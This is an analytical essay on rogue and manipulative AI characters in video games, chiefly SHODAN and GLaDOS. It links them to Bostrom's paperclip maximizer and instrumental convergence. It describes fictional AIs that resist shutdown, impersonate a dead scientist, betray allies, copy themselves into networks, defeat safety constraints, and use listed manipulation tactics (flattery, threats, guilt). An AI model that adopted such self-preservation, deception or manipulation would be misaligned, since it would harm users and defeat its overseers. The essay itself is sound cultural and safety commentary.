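# Rogue, manipulative and optimizing AI in video games

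## The ideas behind games about dangerous machines

Video games have long featured rogue AIs, fictional machines that act against the people who built them or depend on them. Two of the best known are SHODAN, the computer of a space station in *System Shock* (1994), and GLaDOS, who runs the test laboratory in *Portal* (2007). In other games the player plays the machine, as an AI that makes paperclips in *Universal Paperclips* (2017) or as three androids in *Detroit: Become Human* (2018). These games are easier to follow with some terms from philosophy, which describe why a machine might become dangerous, and some from game studies, which describe how a game gets an idea across.

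### Game AI and AI characters

Game developers use "AI" for the code that runs the computer's side of a game, such as the routine that walks a guard along his patrol or turns a monster around when a shot goes off nearby. Much of it is simple. *The Ontology of Incremental Games* (Schmalzer, 2019) gives the example of *Super Mario Bros.* (1985). If the player puts down the controller, the enemies don't plan an attack but keep walking their set routes while the clock runs out.

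An AI character is a fictional figure that the story presents as a thinking machine. SHODAN is one example, and its taunts are recordings that play when the player reaches a certain place or does a certain thing. The code behind such a character can easily be simpler than the code behind an ordinary guard. SHODAN's behaviour therefore shows what a group of writers and designers thought a rogue machine would be like, and how they got players to believe in it, but it is not evidence of how real AI systems behave.

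### Paperclips, and why a clever machine might want them

Much present-day talk about dangerous machines goes back to an example in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). Bostrom imagined a superintelligence (an intellect that far outperforms the best human brains in practically every field) whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would resist any attempt to change that goal, and would turn first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. Writers now call this machine the paperclip maximizer. A maximizer is an agent that always acts to get as much as possible of one thing.

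The paperclip maximizer appears twice in Bostrom's short paper, and people have since argued about what he meant it to teach. The first time, it warns against assuming that machines will have human motives. Bostrom wrote that humans rarely make willing slaves, but a superintelligence could have serving humanity as its top goal and no desire to free itself. It could just as well have making paperclips as its top goal. Later, the same machine is an accident, built by a well-meaning team of programmers who made a big mistake in designing its goals. It is misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from what its makers wanted, though it bears them no ill will.

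Nine years later, *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) set out two general claims behind the example. The orthogonality thesis holds that, in principle, an agent could have almost any final goal, however clever or stupid it is. For instance, a machine cleverer than every human could care only about counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

Bostrom argues that a machine could be very intelligent and still count sand without ever finding it pointless. By intelligence he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and that skill can serve any end. Even if there are moral facts that move everyone who fully grasps them, a machine might plan superbly and still lack the faculty needed to grasp them. The argument is strong because it claims fairly little. The thesis is about which minds are possible, and Bostrom adds in a footnote that it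 does not cover how easy it would be to give a machine any particular goal. It therefore gives no basis for estimating the probability that someone will build a paperclip maximizer.

His other claim, the instrumental convergence thesis, is about what such machines would do. An instrumental goal is something an agent seeks as a means to some further goal. Most such goals suit only particular ends, but a few help with nearly any final goal, so almost any intelligent agent is likely to pursue them. Bostrom lists five of these, and the paperclip machine illustrates them all:

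- Self-preservation: a machine that someone has switched off makes no more paperclips.
- Keeping its goal: if an engineer rewrites the machine to prefer staples, there will be fewer paperclips in future.
- Getting smarter: a better planner finds more ways to make paperclips.
- Better technology: an improved factory gets more paperclips out of the same steel.
- Resources: more steel makes more paperclips, and so does more of everything else.

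The machine doesn't have to hate anyone to do any of this. Humans are a possible threat because they might try to switch it off, and Bostrom notes that "they certainly constitute physical resources" too. A modest goal doesn't obviously help either. Suppose a machine is told to make exactly 32 paperclips. It makes them, counts them again in case it miscounted, then builds better instruments to check the count, and continues as long as checking doesn't conflict with its goals.

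Bostrom credits the idea to two 2008 papers by Stephen Omohundro, who wrote of "basic drives" in advanced AI systems. Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that the machine feels and might resist. He points out that most people have good reason to file a tax return, but nobody says they have a drive to do it. He also limits the claim in ways that retellings tend to omit. Expansion may not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks easy ways to gather resources or faces rivals as strong as itself. Knowing that a machine will seek resources is also not enough to predict how it will get them.

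People who play games know this kind of reasoning from experience. According to Vice's article on *Universal Paperclips*, Omohundro's drives are how players already optimise their own performance in games such as *Civilization*. A player who is trying to win hoards resources and buys the upgrade that speeds up later upgrades, mostly without malice towards whoever is in the way. This gives games an unusual way to explain a maximizer, since a designer can give players a number and a button that raises it.

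### What the player does, and what the player finds

A mechanic is a rule of a game that the player acts through, such as buying, shooting or choosing a reply. Scholars have not agreed on a definition. Lo, Thue and Carstensdottir (2021) found 49 explicit definitions of "game mechanics" in the research literature and several prominent books, some similar but none identical. Sicart's *Defining Game Mechanics* calls them "methods invoked by agents for interacting with the game world", which is close to how most players would use the word. An incremental game consists almost entirely of mechanics. The player makes a number grow, and spends it to make it grow faster.

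The player character is the figure whose actions the player controls. In *Portal* this is Chell, a test subject who never speaks, so GLaDOS does all the talking. Much of the story in these games happens before the player character arrives and is usually told through audio logs, which are recordings found in the game world. In *System Shock*, the player finds logs all over the station in which crew members, most of whom SHODAN has since killed, discover what it is doing.

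A branching ending depends on what the player chose or did. *Deus Ex* (2000) has three endings, and the player picks one by carrying it out in the last level. One is a merger ending, in which a human, or humanity, joins with a machine intelligence.

### Rules and fiction

The Swedish game researcher Jonas Linderoth divided a game into its system and its guise. As Schmalzer explains the terms, the system is the rules and mechanics, and the guise is the fiction laid over them. In chess, the system is a board of 64 squares and the moves each piece may make, and the guise is a war between two royal courts.

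Aarseth (2004) argues in *Genre Trouble*, a well-known attack on reading games as stories, that a game's guise matters very little. Chess played with rocks in the mud, or with figures of the Simpson family, is still chess. He says he does not even see the body of the adventurer Lara Croft when he plays, because a different body would not change how he plays.

Some evidence supports him. *This is not a Door* (Linderoth and Bennerstedt, 2007) describes two boys playing an educational game about Swedish history, in which they had to trade goods such as grain and iron. The boys traded without using the idea of grain, pointing at the screen and calling it "it". They learned the game but not the history it depicted. If players always treated fiction this way, a game about a murderous computer would teach them only which doors the computer locks and how to open them.

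Ian Bogost, a game designer and scholar, also puts the rules first but draws a more hopeful conclusion. In *The Rhetoric of Video Games*, Bogost (2008) uses the term "procedural rhetoric" for making an argument through a game's rules instead of its words or pictures. One of his examples is *The McDonald's Videogame*, by the Italian art collective Molleindustria, in which the player runs a burger company's pastures, slaughterhouse, restaurant and head office. Growth hormones speed up the cattle but anger health critics, whom the head office can buy off. To get more grazing land, the player must bribe a governor or bulldoze rainforest. The game's argument is that the global fast-food business needs corruption, and players encounter it when they cannot keep the company going for long without corrupting somebody.

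Bogost also gives an example from his own five-year-old son. Playing *Animal Crossing*, a game about life in a village of animals, the boy worked out that buying more things meant needing a bigger house, which meant a bigger debt and then more room to fill. These two anecdotes are weak evidence, partly because one comes from the man who came up with the theory. But in both, children learned what the system made them deal with. The boys could ignore what grain was because nothing in the trading depended on it, while Bogost's son couldn't ignore debt because the rules made him pay it.

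That suggests testing games about machine risk by checking whether the danger is in the rules or only in the cutscenes. Rules can express a claim, but they don't prove it. Corruption is rewarded in Molleindustria's game because Molleindustria wrote the rules that way. Likewise, if a harmless order ends the world in a game, it does so because the designers wrote rules that make it happen.

Aarseth's view still seems too strong for games of this kind. If the burger game kept its rules but had a different fiction, such as running a wizards' school, its criticism of the fast-food business would disappear. Players learn from the fiction what the rules are about. Schmalzer argues that the fiction and the system are unusually close in *Universal Paperclips*, since both are a computer pursuing a number.

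### What the machines want

Under the orthogonality thesis, a writer could give a machine any goal, but the best-known games use a small set of motives, some of them very human.

In *System Shock*, SHODAN's motive is pride. It comes to see itself as a god and the crew as insects, a human failing of the sort Bostrom warned against reading into machines. The wish to be free is the other motive that designers plainly borrowed from people. In *Detroit: Become Human*, androids that begin as household and police equipment come to want lives of their own. Bostrom thought a machine could be intelligent and still content to serve, but the game's plot depends on androids that are not.

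*Soma* (2015) is closer to the accident he described. The WAU, the system that maintains an undersea research station, must keep people alive, and it interprets this so literally that it goes on preserving bodies and minds in conditions few people would call life. In his 2003 paper, Bostrom calls a milder version of this a "false utopia", in which a machine brings about something that sounded desirable but loses what mattered.

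The Reapers, the giant machines of *Mass Effect 3* (2012), act on a false theory of what protects life. The intelligence that directs them has concluded that advanced civilisations will always build machines that wipe out all organic life, so it harvests each civilisation before that can happen, believing that this helps. The geth, robots in the first *Mass Effect* (2007), fought their makers for a simpler reason, to avoid being shut down. Of the motives here, self-preservation fits both traditions best, since every animal has it and Bostrom argues that almost any machine with a goal would have it too.

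GLaDOS is harder to classify. Her job is to run tests, and she pursues it even when it kills the subject, but by the end of *Portal* she also seems to hold a grudge. Mixed cases like hers are common, perhaps because it is hard to write good dialogue for a pure maximizer.

### The main games by date

- 1994: *System Shock* (Looking Glass Technologies). A hacker fights SHODAN for control of a space station.
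- 1999: *System Shock 2* (Irrational Games and Looking Glass Studios). SHODAN returns, at first under a dead woman's name.
- 2000: *Deus Ex* (Ion Storm). An agent caught up in a world conspiracy can end the story by merging with an AI.
- 2003: *Deus Ex: Invisible War* (Ion Storm). One ending joins all of humanity to that AI.
- October 2007: *Portal* (Valve). GLaDOS guides a test subject through a series of deadly rooms.
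- November 2007: *Mass Effect* (BioWare). The geth attack human colonies, and the Reapers stand behind them.
- 2010: *Mass Effect 2* (BioWare). A geth can join the player's crew.
- 2011: *Portal 2* (Valve). GLaDOS loses her laboratory to a machine that engineers designed to have bad ideas.
- 2012: *Mass Effect 3* (BioWare). The player learns why the Reapers kill and decides what becomes of them.
- 2015: *Soma* (Frictional Games). The WAU keeps the last people on an undersea station alive, after a fashion.
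- February 2017: *Horizon Zero Dawn* (Guerrilla Games). A hunter learns how self-copying war machines stripped the Earth of life.
- February 2017: *Nier: Automata* (PlatinumGames). Androids fight a long war against machines on an Earth without people.
- 9 October 2017: *Universal Paperclips*. 50 Years of Text Games' *2017* credits Frank Lantz, with Bennett Foddy and Hilary Lantz.
- 2018: *Detroit: Become Human* (Quantic Dream). Three androids obey, run or revolt as the player chooses.
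- 2022: *Horizon Forbidden West* (Guerrilla Games). The same hunter tries to restore the AI that brought life back to Earth.
- 2023: *System Shock* (Nightdive Studios). A remake of the 1994 game.
- 2025: *System Shock 2: 25th Anniversary Remaster* (Nightdive Studios). An updated edition of the 1999 sequel.

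## How SHODAN threatens and deceives the player in System Shock

*System Shock* takes place in 2072 on Citadel Station, a research and mining station near Saturn owned by the company TriOptimum. The station's computer is SHODAN, short for Sentient Hyper-Optimized Data Access Network. The writers first tried to avoid calling the character "he" or "she", but players and developers have mostly said "she" since an actress voiced the role.

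### The hack that frees her

The player character is a hacker whom TriOptimum catches trying to access its files on the station. Edward Diego, an executive, offers to drop the charges and give him a military-grade neural implant if he secretly removes SHODAN's ethical constraints, which stand in the way of Diego's plan to steal an experimental virus and sell it as a weapon. The hacker does it, has the surgery and spends six months in a healing coma. By the time he wakes up, SHODAN has killed most of the crew, turned the others into mutants and cyborgs, and begun preparing to fire the station's mining laser at Earth's cities. The player spends the whole game dealing with a disaster that their own character caused.

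The hack explains why SHODAN is willing to kill people, but not why she wants to be a god. Removing a mind's restraints doesn't explain what it wanted to do in the first place. Bostrom's instrumental goals explain part of her behavior, since a station computer without scruples might well seize the robots and the doors to stop anyone from switching it off, whatever its job was. But it would presumably then go back to running the station rather than try to become a god.

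In Rock Paper Shotgun's *The Girl Who Wanted To Be God* (2009), the critic Kieron Gillen explains SHODAN's ambition as her own decision. She was already god of her own small domain, and once free to reconsider her limits, she concluded that she should be god of everything. Nobody in the story gives her that ambition. The game's writers seem to have assumed that it comes naturally to a clever mind without constraints, an assumption that the orthogonality thesis rejects.

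SHODAN also differs from the kind of accident Bostrom had in mind, in which a programmer gets an AI's goals wrong. In her case, someone disables a working safeguard for money, which was closer to what interested the developers, Looking Glass. In Rock Paper Shotgun's *System Shock*, an oral history of the game, the programmer Greg Travis calls it a story about corporate greed, isolation and betrayal. The designer Austin Grossman remembers that the project lead, Doug Church, was obsessed with the idea of an employer hiring someone and then betraying them.

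### Cameras, taunts and plans

For most of the game, SHODAN has no body to shoot at. In one of her taunts she says, "With cameras as my eyes and nodes as my hands, I rule here." Her power over each deck is represented by a security level, which falls as the player destroys her security cameras, and some doors stay locked until it is low enough. Church explains in *System Shock*, a history of the game that shares its title, that the designers might put twelve cameras on a level, require the player to destroy eight, and leave the rest optional.

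SHODAN taunts the player during play and backs up her threats with attacks. Dorian Hart, who wrote much of the 1994 game's text, says in PC Invasion's *System Shock 2 roundtable interview with developers Jon Chey and Dorian Hart* that villains of the time could talk in cutscenes but had little effect on play from moment to moment. Early in *System Shock*, the player has to destroy some equipment to advance the plot. SHODAN warns against it, and when the player goes ahead, enemies appear all around and attack. Later, the player can cross a chasm only by using rocket boots on a ramp. Players who do this hear SHODAN say "nice jump" and face a group of gun turrets on the far side. One of Hart's interviewers remembered getting an emailed death threat from her outside a room and standing at the door for about five minutes, deciding what to do.

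Grossman told Rock Paper Shotgun that the developers used the triggers for these taunts to follow what the player was doing and comment on it, and that "in a sense, SHODAN would represent us". SHODAN seems to be watching the player because a designer guessed, months before, where players would go. The programmer Rob Fermier said the designers wanted players to hate SHODAN because she had messed with them directly, and not just because the story told them to. The team also planned an ending, which never went into the game, where the game would seem to crash after her defeat. The player's commands would stop working, and the player would begin to suspect that SHODAN had got into the real computer.

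Each time the hacker stops one of SHODAN's plans, she turns to another. He ruins the laser by firing it into the station's own shields, so she prepares to infect Earth with the virus. He jettisons the chambers where it is growing, so she tries to copy herself into Earth's computer networks. He blows up the four antennas she needs for that and sets the station to self-destruct, so she tries to keep him aboard while the bridge, with her inside, separates and moves to a safe distance. He reaches the bridge in time and beats her in cyberspace, a 3D representation of the inside of the computer network.

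When a plan fails, SHODAN pursues the same goal by another method, which is believable for a capable opponent with only one goal. It is less believable that she gives one person time to deal with each plan in turn, but a game needs a threat that the player can beat.

### Why the crew had to die

The player learns how SHODAN took the station mostly from logs left by the dead crew. In PC Gamer's *Let's just kill everyone on the station*, the programmer Marc LeBlanc says the idea began as a way to avoid conversations. Role-playing games of the time had players talk to characters by picking lines from a menu. The team found this especially awkward in a game that otherwise felt like a simulation of a real place. LeBlanc credits Grossman with the idea of killing everyone on the station and letting the player read their diaries.

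The participants don't quite agree on who thought of it. Warren Spector, the producer, told Rock Paper Shotgun that Church probably suggested killing everybody, while Grossman said he had pitched the logs. Both accounts could be true, since these are separate ideas. Grossman's models included the scene in *The Fellowship of the Ring* where Gandalf reads out the dwarves' record of their downfall, and *Spoon River Anthology*, Edgar Lee Masters's book of poems spoken by the people of one small town.

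Looking Glass included the massacre on Citadel Station, the main proof of how dangerous SHODAN is, partly because no one at the studio could write a conversation menu they liked. That is a good reason not to treat the death toll as a considered forecast about machines. The massacre also made SHODAN a much stronger character because, apart from a few messages from Earth, she is the only one left who can respond to what the player does.

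### The voice

The first release came on floppy disks, which had no room for recorded speech, so SHODAN's lines and the logs were text. A later CD edition added voices. In Singapore-MIT GAMBIT Game Lab's *Looking Glass Studios Interview Series*, sound designer Greg LoPiccolo recalls asking Terri Brosius, his bandmate in the Boston rock band Tribe, to play SHODAN. He thought her voice suited the part, but according to *System Shock*, she got it by default as the only woman on the creative staff.

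LoPiccolo edited Terri Brosius's recordings by hand, line by line, because the software of the time automated little of the work. He took the jumps in pitch and the stuttered repetitions from Max Headroom, a supposedly computer-generated television host of the 1980s. He took the idea of a voice that deteriorates from HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. SHODAN's voice has a few glitches early on and many more by the end, when she is meant to sound as if she is breaking down. Terri Brosius has said that she tried to speak without emotion. Most players hear plenty of it, so much of SHODAN's malice must come from the script and the editing. For the sequel, Terri's husband Eric Brosius took over the sound, spent two to four hours on each line, and made SHODAN stutter more when she was more annoyed.

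### Dr Polito's orders

*System Shock 2* begins 42 years later on the *Von Braun*, humanity's first faster-than-light starship. A soldier wakes from frozen sleep with part of his memory gone and implants he can't account for. A scientist, Dr Janice Polito, contacts him, guides him out before his part of the ship loses its air, and tells him to meet her on deck 4. Most of the crew now belong to the Many, a hive mind that spreads through parasites and controls the ship's computer, XERXES.

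It takes hours of play to reach deck 4. Along the way, Polito sends the soldier on errands, such as restarting the engine core, that earn the player "cyber modules" to buy new abilities. She is unpleasant throughout, but the player does as she says because the game offers no other way forward. When the soldier reaches her, he finds that she killed herself some time ago and that SHODAN has been sending the messages in her name.

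Part of SHODAN had survived the first game in a pod that the hacker ejected from Citadel Station. The *Von Braun*'s crew found it, and Polito switched her back on. The Many descend from her experiments, and she wants them dead because they no longer obey her. She also arranged the soldier's implants. SF Encyclopedia's *System Shock* contrasts the first game, in which players must destroy something their character made, with the second, in which they must destroy the AI that made their character.

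Ken Levine, the lead designer, said in GameSpot's *The Greatest Games of All Time* that his overriding goal was "to corrupt the relationship of the player with the game". He said that characters in games are sometimes betrayed, but players never are. In Ghost Story Games' *What Might have Been* (2010), he recalled that some of the team resisted the idea and that the scene on deck 4 became the hardest in the game to script.

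Levine distinguishes between deceiving a character and deceiving the player. Iago deceives Othello but not the audience. A film with a twist can deceive its audience too, but they only watch. In *System Shock 2*, players form a false belief and then act on it for hours. The lie also exploits a habit unrelated to the story. People who play this kind of game learn that the voice stating the next objective is how the designers tell them what to do, so they trust Polito roughly as they would trust a menu.

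Hart guessed to PC Invasion that players were split "maybe 50-50" between those who fell for SHODAN's impersonation of Polito and those who didn't. He was remembering a game from well over a decade earlier, and nobody seems to have counted. He thought most of the players who worked it out did so from Polito's attitude. The packaging can't have helped the deception, since SHODAN's face filled the front of the box. Jon Chey, the project manager, explained that she was one of the few things they had to sell the game with.

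A player who saw through Polito on the first deck still had to run the same errands. The deception changed what players believed, but they had no other way to proceed, so their obedience is little evidence of whether people would obey a manipulative machine if they had an alternative.

### Working for SHODAN

The alliance continues after the truth comes out, and for most of the game SHODAN's hold over the player comes from being useful. Remo's essay *System Shock 2* (2010) points out that SHODAN, XERXES and the Many can harm one another at their core only through the player. SHODAN is brilliant but has no physical power, and she depends on a human she despises. The player needs her just as badly. Remo compares the situation to *The Silence of the Lambs*, where the heroine knows how dangerous Hannibal Lecter is but has to ask for his help anyway.

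The player can disobey SHODAN when an explosion opens a cargo bay from which Delacroix, her other human agent, has sent a call for help. SHODAN forbids the player to go in. Players who enter anyway find Delacroix dead, along with a final log that describes how SHODAN betrayed her. SHODAN then takes away some of their cyber modules. The team had considered a similar punishment for the 1994 game but never built it. Because players couldn't speak, Levine wanted them to be able to answer SHODAN by disobeying her.

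Rock Paper Shotgun's Gillen suspected that most people went in just to spite SHODAN. The penalty is mild, but she takes back some of the modules she gave the player for obeying her, so the player learns that her generosity meant little.

Once the soldier has killed the core of the Many, SHODAN turns on him. She has adapted the ship's engine, which works by altering the space around it, to remake reality from her own memories. The soldier defeats her inside a broken copy of Citadel Station. In the last scene, one of the two survivors who fled in an escape pod begins to speak in SHODAN's voice.

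### Durandal and AM

*Marathon*, which Bungie released for the Macintosh three months after *System Shock*, has an AI called Durandal, whose job on a colony ship was largely opening and closing doors. He has gone "rampant", the series' word for an AI that outgrows its limits and passes through melancholy, anger and jealousy. When aliens attack the ship, he uses the chaos to get free. He communicates only through text on wall terminals, where the player also reads what to do next. For much of the game, the player therefore takes orders from an AI that mocks them and openly uses them. The second half of *System Shock 2*, released five years later, is similar, except that SHODAN has first given the player orders under a false name.

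AM, the computer in *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream* (1995), comes from a 1967 short story by Harlan Ellison, who helped design the game and voiced AM. AM was built for a world war and has killed nearly everyone out of hatred for its makers. It keeps five people alive only to torture them, and puts each through a scenario built around their own guilt or weakness. The player guides them through these scenarios and does best by making them behave better than AM expects.

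Durandal wants freedom, AM wants revenge and SHODAN wants worship. All three motives involve feelings about people, so none of these AIs is much like Bostrom's paperclip machine, which would kill everyone without feeling anything about them.

### Remakes and newer games

Nightdive Studios told the Epic Games Store that keeping the story, level design and difficulty intact was a core requirement for its 2023 remake of *System Shock*. In Shacknews' *A System Shock remake priority was getting SHODAN's original voice on board*, Nightdive's chief executive, Stephen Kick, says he approached Terri Brosius, who first voiced SHODAN, before the team began exploring the project.

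The logs in the remake show SHODAN partly as a bad scientist. In one, transcribed in BreezeWiki's *Discovery*, she takes over Diego's virus: "Where Diego sought to profit from death, I shall usher in new life." In another, in BreezeWiki's *Results*, she notes that 47 per cent of her specimens were "remade", decides that the flaw must be in the specimens, and picks Earth for a larger trial.

The remake's biggest change is its ending. In 1994 Looking Glass considered letting players choose between destroying SHODAN and restoring her ethical constraints, but dropped the second option because it was too hard to build. In the remake, the player restores the constraints and SHODAN becomes docile again. This makes the story tidier, because the hacker undoes his own hack. It is also more optimistic about machines, because it implies that restoring the safeguard immediately erases months of SHODAN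 believing herself a god.

The computer that runs a sealed station and turns on its people has lasted in games for more than thirty years with fairly small changes. The 2025 remaster of *System Shock 2* updates how the game looks and runs but keeps the Polito plot. Capcom's *Pragmata* (2026) again puts a hostile AI in charge of a closed place, this time a research station on the Moon. The player controls a man who shoots the station's robots while his companion, an android girl, hacks them, so the player now has a machine as an ally. Bungie's new *Marathon* (2026) moves further from the pattern, as a multiplayer game in which people compete to get out alive with what they have found and much of the danger comes from other players.

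### A human tyrant in a machine's voice

Someone worried about real AI could fairly object that SHODAN is essentially a human tyrant with a filtered voice. Gillen, who admires the character, largely agrees. He thinks she isn't mad, and that she differs from other fictional computers because she is petty, which is normally a human trait. He also reads her as a former slave determined never to be a victim again. Den of Geek's *How the System Shock Remake Modernizes a PC Gaming Classic* is more sympathetic and describes a somewhat tragic figure looking for a place where she belongs. These readings differ on what SHODAN feels, but they all explain her as if she were a person.

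The objection seems right about SHODAN's motive. Her insults achieve nothing, and they nearly give her away while she is posing as Polito. A machine that only wanted the soldier's help would have been charming to him, so players would be wrong to conclude from *System Shock 2* that a deceitful AI will be rude.

SHODAN's conduct is a more plausible picture of a dangerous AI than her motives are. She spreads to other computers when her own is in danger. While she is weak, she hides who she is and rewards people for helping her, then betrays them once she no longer needs them. Bostrom later called this sort of change a "treacherous turn" and argued that a machine with nearly any goal, proud or not, would have reason to cooperate until it could win. He worried that nobody would see the betrayal coming, but the player expects SHODAN's well in advance, so only the Polito episode closely matches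 his scenario.

The same game also has a much less human AI, XERXES. After Citadel Station, TriOptimum took care to give it no real mind of its own. It has no ambition or grudges, and it makes its announcements in the same calm voice whether the subject is a poetry reading or the glory of the Many. Remo notes that XERXES was easier for the Many to take over because it never judges its orders.

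## How GLaDOS guides and manipulates the player in Portal

*Portal* opens with Chell, the silent test subject, waking in a glass cell in the Aperture Science Enrichment Center, a laboratory that seems to have no staff. A computer voice says it hopes she enjoyed her "brief detention in the relaxation vault" and lets her out into the first of a series of test chambers, each a puzzle with an exit to reach. Chell soon gets a gun that shoots portals, which are pairs of linked holes in walls, floors and ceilings. Whatever goes into one comes out of the other at the same speed, so a long fall into a portal in the floor can become a long jump out of a wall.

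GLaDOS is the voice that introduces the test chambers, congratulates Chell on finishing them and promises cake at the end. After the last test, the platform Chell is riding carries her towards a fire instead, while GLaDOS thanks her for taking part and says goodbye. To escape, the player has to shoot a portal at a spot the flames can't reach. Chell is then loose behind the walls of the laboratory, and GLaDOS wants her to come back.

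### "When does the game start?"

Valve worked on *Portal* for a year without GLaDOS, designer Robin Walker says in Kerr (2017), *How GLaDOS solved one of Portal's biggest problems*. Playtesters enjoyed the 14 levels the team had ready, but they took them for a tutorial and kept asking when the game would start. This scared the developers, because learning to use portals was the whole game. They decided to add an antagonist who could begin by introducing and rewarding the player and later oppose them. The team also had few artists, and a character who was mostly a voice needed little art. In GamesRadar+'s *GlaDOS was added to Portal because playtesters kept asking*, Walker adds that players perhaps needed some idea of what failure could be.

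Three other members of the team, Kim Swift, Erik Wolpaw and Jeep Barnett, told the story a little differently soon after release, in an article excerpted in Game Developer's *Inside The Making Of Portal* (2008). Wolpaw, the writer, used a text-to-speech program to record some announcements for the first room. He continued making them for other chambers while he looked for a proper story. The team then noticed that the announcements were what kept playtesters playing, and that players were becoming attached to the voice.

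In Walker's version the team chose a villain to solve a problem, while in the other account a stopgap turned out to be the solution. The second account is probably more reliable on the order of events, since it is ten years closer to them. In both, GLaDOS began as a way to keep people interested in a long series of lessons, and the idea of a dangerous machine developed from that.

### A teacher who lies

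In Combine OverWiki's *Developer commentary/Portal*, a transcript of the team's recorded remarks, Walker calls the game "effectively an extended player training exercise". Players learn mostly from the design of the rooms. One early puzzle makes them walk through at least five portals in a set order, so that nobody can solve it by accident without understanding what a portal is. GLaDOS seldom explains a puzzle in words. The main exception is momentum, the hardest idea to teach, which she sums up as "speedy thing goes in, speedy thing comes out". But she sounds like the teacher because she announces each lesson and praises the player.

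Like SHODAN's impersonation of Dr Polito, this relies on players' habit of trusting the voice that gives them instructions, but GLaDOS hides much less. She tells Chell that one chamber will go unmonitored, then admits she lied. Later she says a test is impossible and urges Chell to give up, then congratulates her for carrying on. Players who solve that chamber have learned to trust what they see in the room over what GLaDOS says. They need that lesson at the fire pit, where GLaDOS wants them to do nothing and burn to death, but they can escape by using a skill they learned in her tests.

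Ellen McLain, who plays GLaDOS, recorded the part by imitating a text-to-speech program's reading of each line. Until the fire pit she keeps to a computerised monotone. After it GLaDOS becomes steadily more expressive, as if the official manner had been an effort. Her methods change too. These lines, from Portal Wiki's *GLaDOS voice lines (Portal)*, are roughly in the order in which players hear them:

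- Honesty about small lies: "we will stop enhancing the truth in three, two". Static cuts off the rest.
- Flattery: "Unbelievable! You, Subject Name Here, must be the pride of Subject Hometown Here."
- Bribery: "Quit now and cake will be served immediately."
- Borrowed authority: "an independent panel of ethicists has absolved the Enrichment Center". This is to get Chell to destroy something she may have grown fond of.
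- Renaming an attack: "we pretended we were going to murder you". She calls the fire pit the final challenge and offers a party.
- Sowing doubt: "You're not even going the right way."
- Nostalgia: "Didn't we have some fun, though?"
- Blame: "This is your fault. It didn't have to be like this."
- Threats: "Turn back or I will kill you."
- Guilt: "This isn't brave. It's murder. What did I ever do to you?"
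- Loneliness: "you don't have any other friends". She says that Chell's file confirms it.
- A hostage: "Stop squirming and die like an adult or I'm going to delete your backup." The backup is a scan of Chell's brain that GLaDOS says she has made.

It's hard to say whether GLaDOS's tactics would work on players who had a real choice. In the chambers, players go where she sends them because the exit is there. During the escape, they ignore her because the rest of the game is ahead and they can't go back for the cake. The companion cube is a better test because players could leave it behind.

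### The companion cube

Chamber 17 has a hall where balls of energy fly at the player, and Valve wanted players to carry a box through it as a shield. Many playtesters left the box behind because they thought the point was to time their run between the balls. According to Shacknews' *GDC 08*, lead designer Swift told an audience of developers that the team was trying to make people drag "this stupid thing" all over the level.

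Wolpaw found the answer in what he called a "declassified government interrogation thing", where he had read that isolated people start getting attached to objects. After Chell has gone through 17 chambers alone, GLaDOS gives her a box with pink hearts on it, calls it the Weighted Companion Cube and asks her to take care of it. She mentions that test subjects often start to see objects as alive. Then she reminds Chell more than once that the cube cannot speak and advises her to ignore anything it says, which suggests to the player that it might speak. According to Sheffield (2008), *Still Alive*, an interview with Swift and Wolpaw, the team once had the cube say something but decided that hinting was stronger.

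Chet Faliszek says in the developer commentary that playtesters had regularly left the box behind, but once GLaDOS talked about it, they wanted to keep it with them all the time. For a game about a manipulative machine, this is unusually good evidence that the dialogue influenced players, because Valve watched people play before and after adding it. Still, the developers gave no figures, and the lines both make the box seem like a friend and tell players that they will need it. Swift described good dialogue as a way to give hints. Some players may have carried the box out of affection, and others because they had finally understood the puzzle.

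Valve didn't want players to carry the cube for the rest of the game, so at the end of the level GLaDOS orders Chell to burn it. The exit stays shut until Chell does. If Chell hesitates, GLaDOS keeps offering justifications, such as that most of Aperture's engineers think the cube probably can't feel much pain, and that if it could talk, it would tell Chell to go on without it. Afterwards, GLaDOS congratulates Chell on killing it faster than any other subject on record. The transcripts contain only this one line for what GLaDOS says after the burning, so players who agonised over it get the same congratulations.

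Burning the cube also teaches players how to use an incinerator. Barnett points out that players later take revenge by putting parts of GLaDOS into a similar one. During that fight, GLaDOS says she invited the cube to Chell's party, but it couldn't come because Chell had murdered it. GLaDOS ordered the burning, yet she uses the player's obedience as proof of bad character.

### Taking GLaDOS apart

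Valve had trouble with the ending. In the first version, lasers chased the player, which was boring. The second had so much rocket and turret fire that nobody paid attention to GLaDOS or her dialogue, Wolpaw told the same audience. In the third, players were supposed to chase her, but they wandered about confused. But playtesters had liked the fire pit, which was one of the easiest puzzles at that stage of the game and felt exciting only because of the time pressure. So the team ended the game with another simple puzzle and a countdown.

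GLaDOS turns out to be an enormous machine hanging from a ceiling, with parts of her personality held in detachable spheres called cores. The first falls out by accident, and she tells Chell to leave it alone, though she doesn't know what it does. After Chell burns it, GLaDOS remembers that it was a morality core, which Aperture's staff installed to make her stop flooding the building with nerve gas. She starts the gas again, and the player has a few minutes to knock off the remaining cores by sending rockets at her through portals, and to burn them.

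The morality core is a joke about safety measures. GLaDOS was wearing it when she ran the deadly tests and when she tried to burn Chell alive. It prevented the crime that had prompted the staff to install it, but apparently little else. Her chamber also contains a red phone, part of another safety plan that has plainly failed by the time Chell finds it. Wolpaw explains in the commentary that somebody's job was to sit beside the phone and call for help if the AI seemed to be turning "sentient and godlike".

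To beat GLaDOS, the player has to burn her cores, which weakens her but also removes her reasons for sparing Chell. After the second core burns, GLaDOS says she had let Chell live only out of curiosity, and that Chell has just destroyed the part that was curious.

Wolpaw told Sheffield that he wanted players to see their actions "cause the villain some emotional pain". Emily Short, who writes interactive fiction, describes a more complicated experience in *Still Alive*, her essay on the game. The time limit made her repeat the fight many times, and by about the tenth attempt she really wanted GLaDOS dead. But hearing the closing speeches repeatedly also gave them more weight, and she began to think that GLaDOS is partly talking about herself when she calls Chell friendless.

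Short theorizes from this that GLaDOS may want company but can't safely trust any human, because humans fitted her with kill switches and excused themselves in advance for using them, as they did with the cube. On this reading, people who build a mind to be disposable should expect it to treat them as disposable too. Short admits that much of this is conjecture and thinks the game doesn't actually tell that story.

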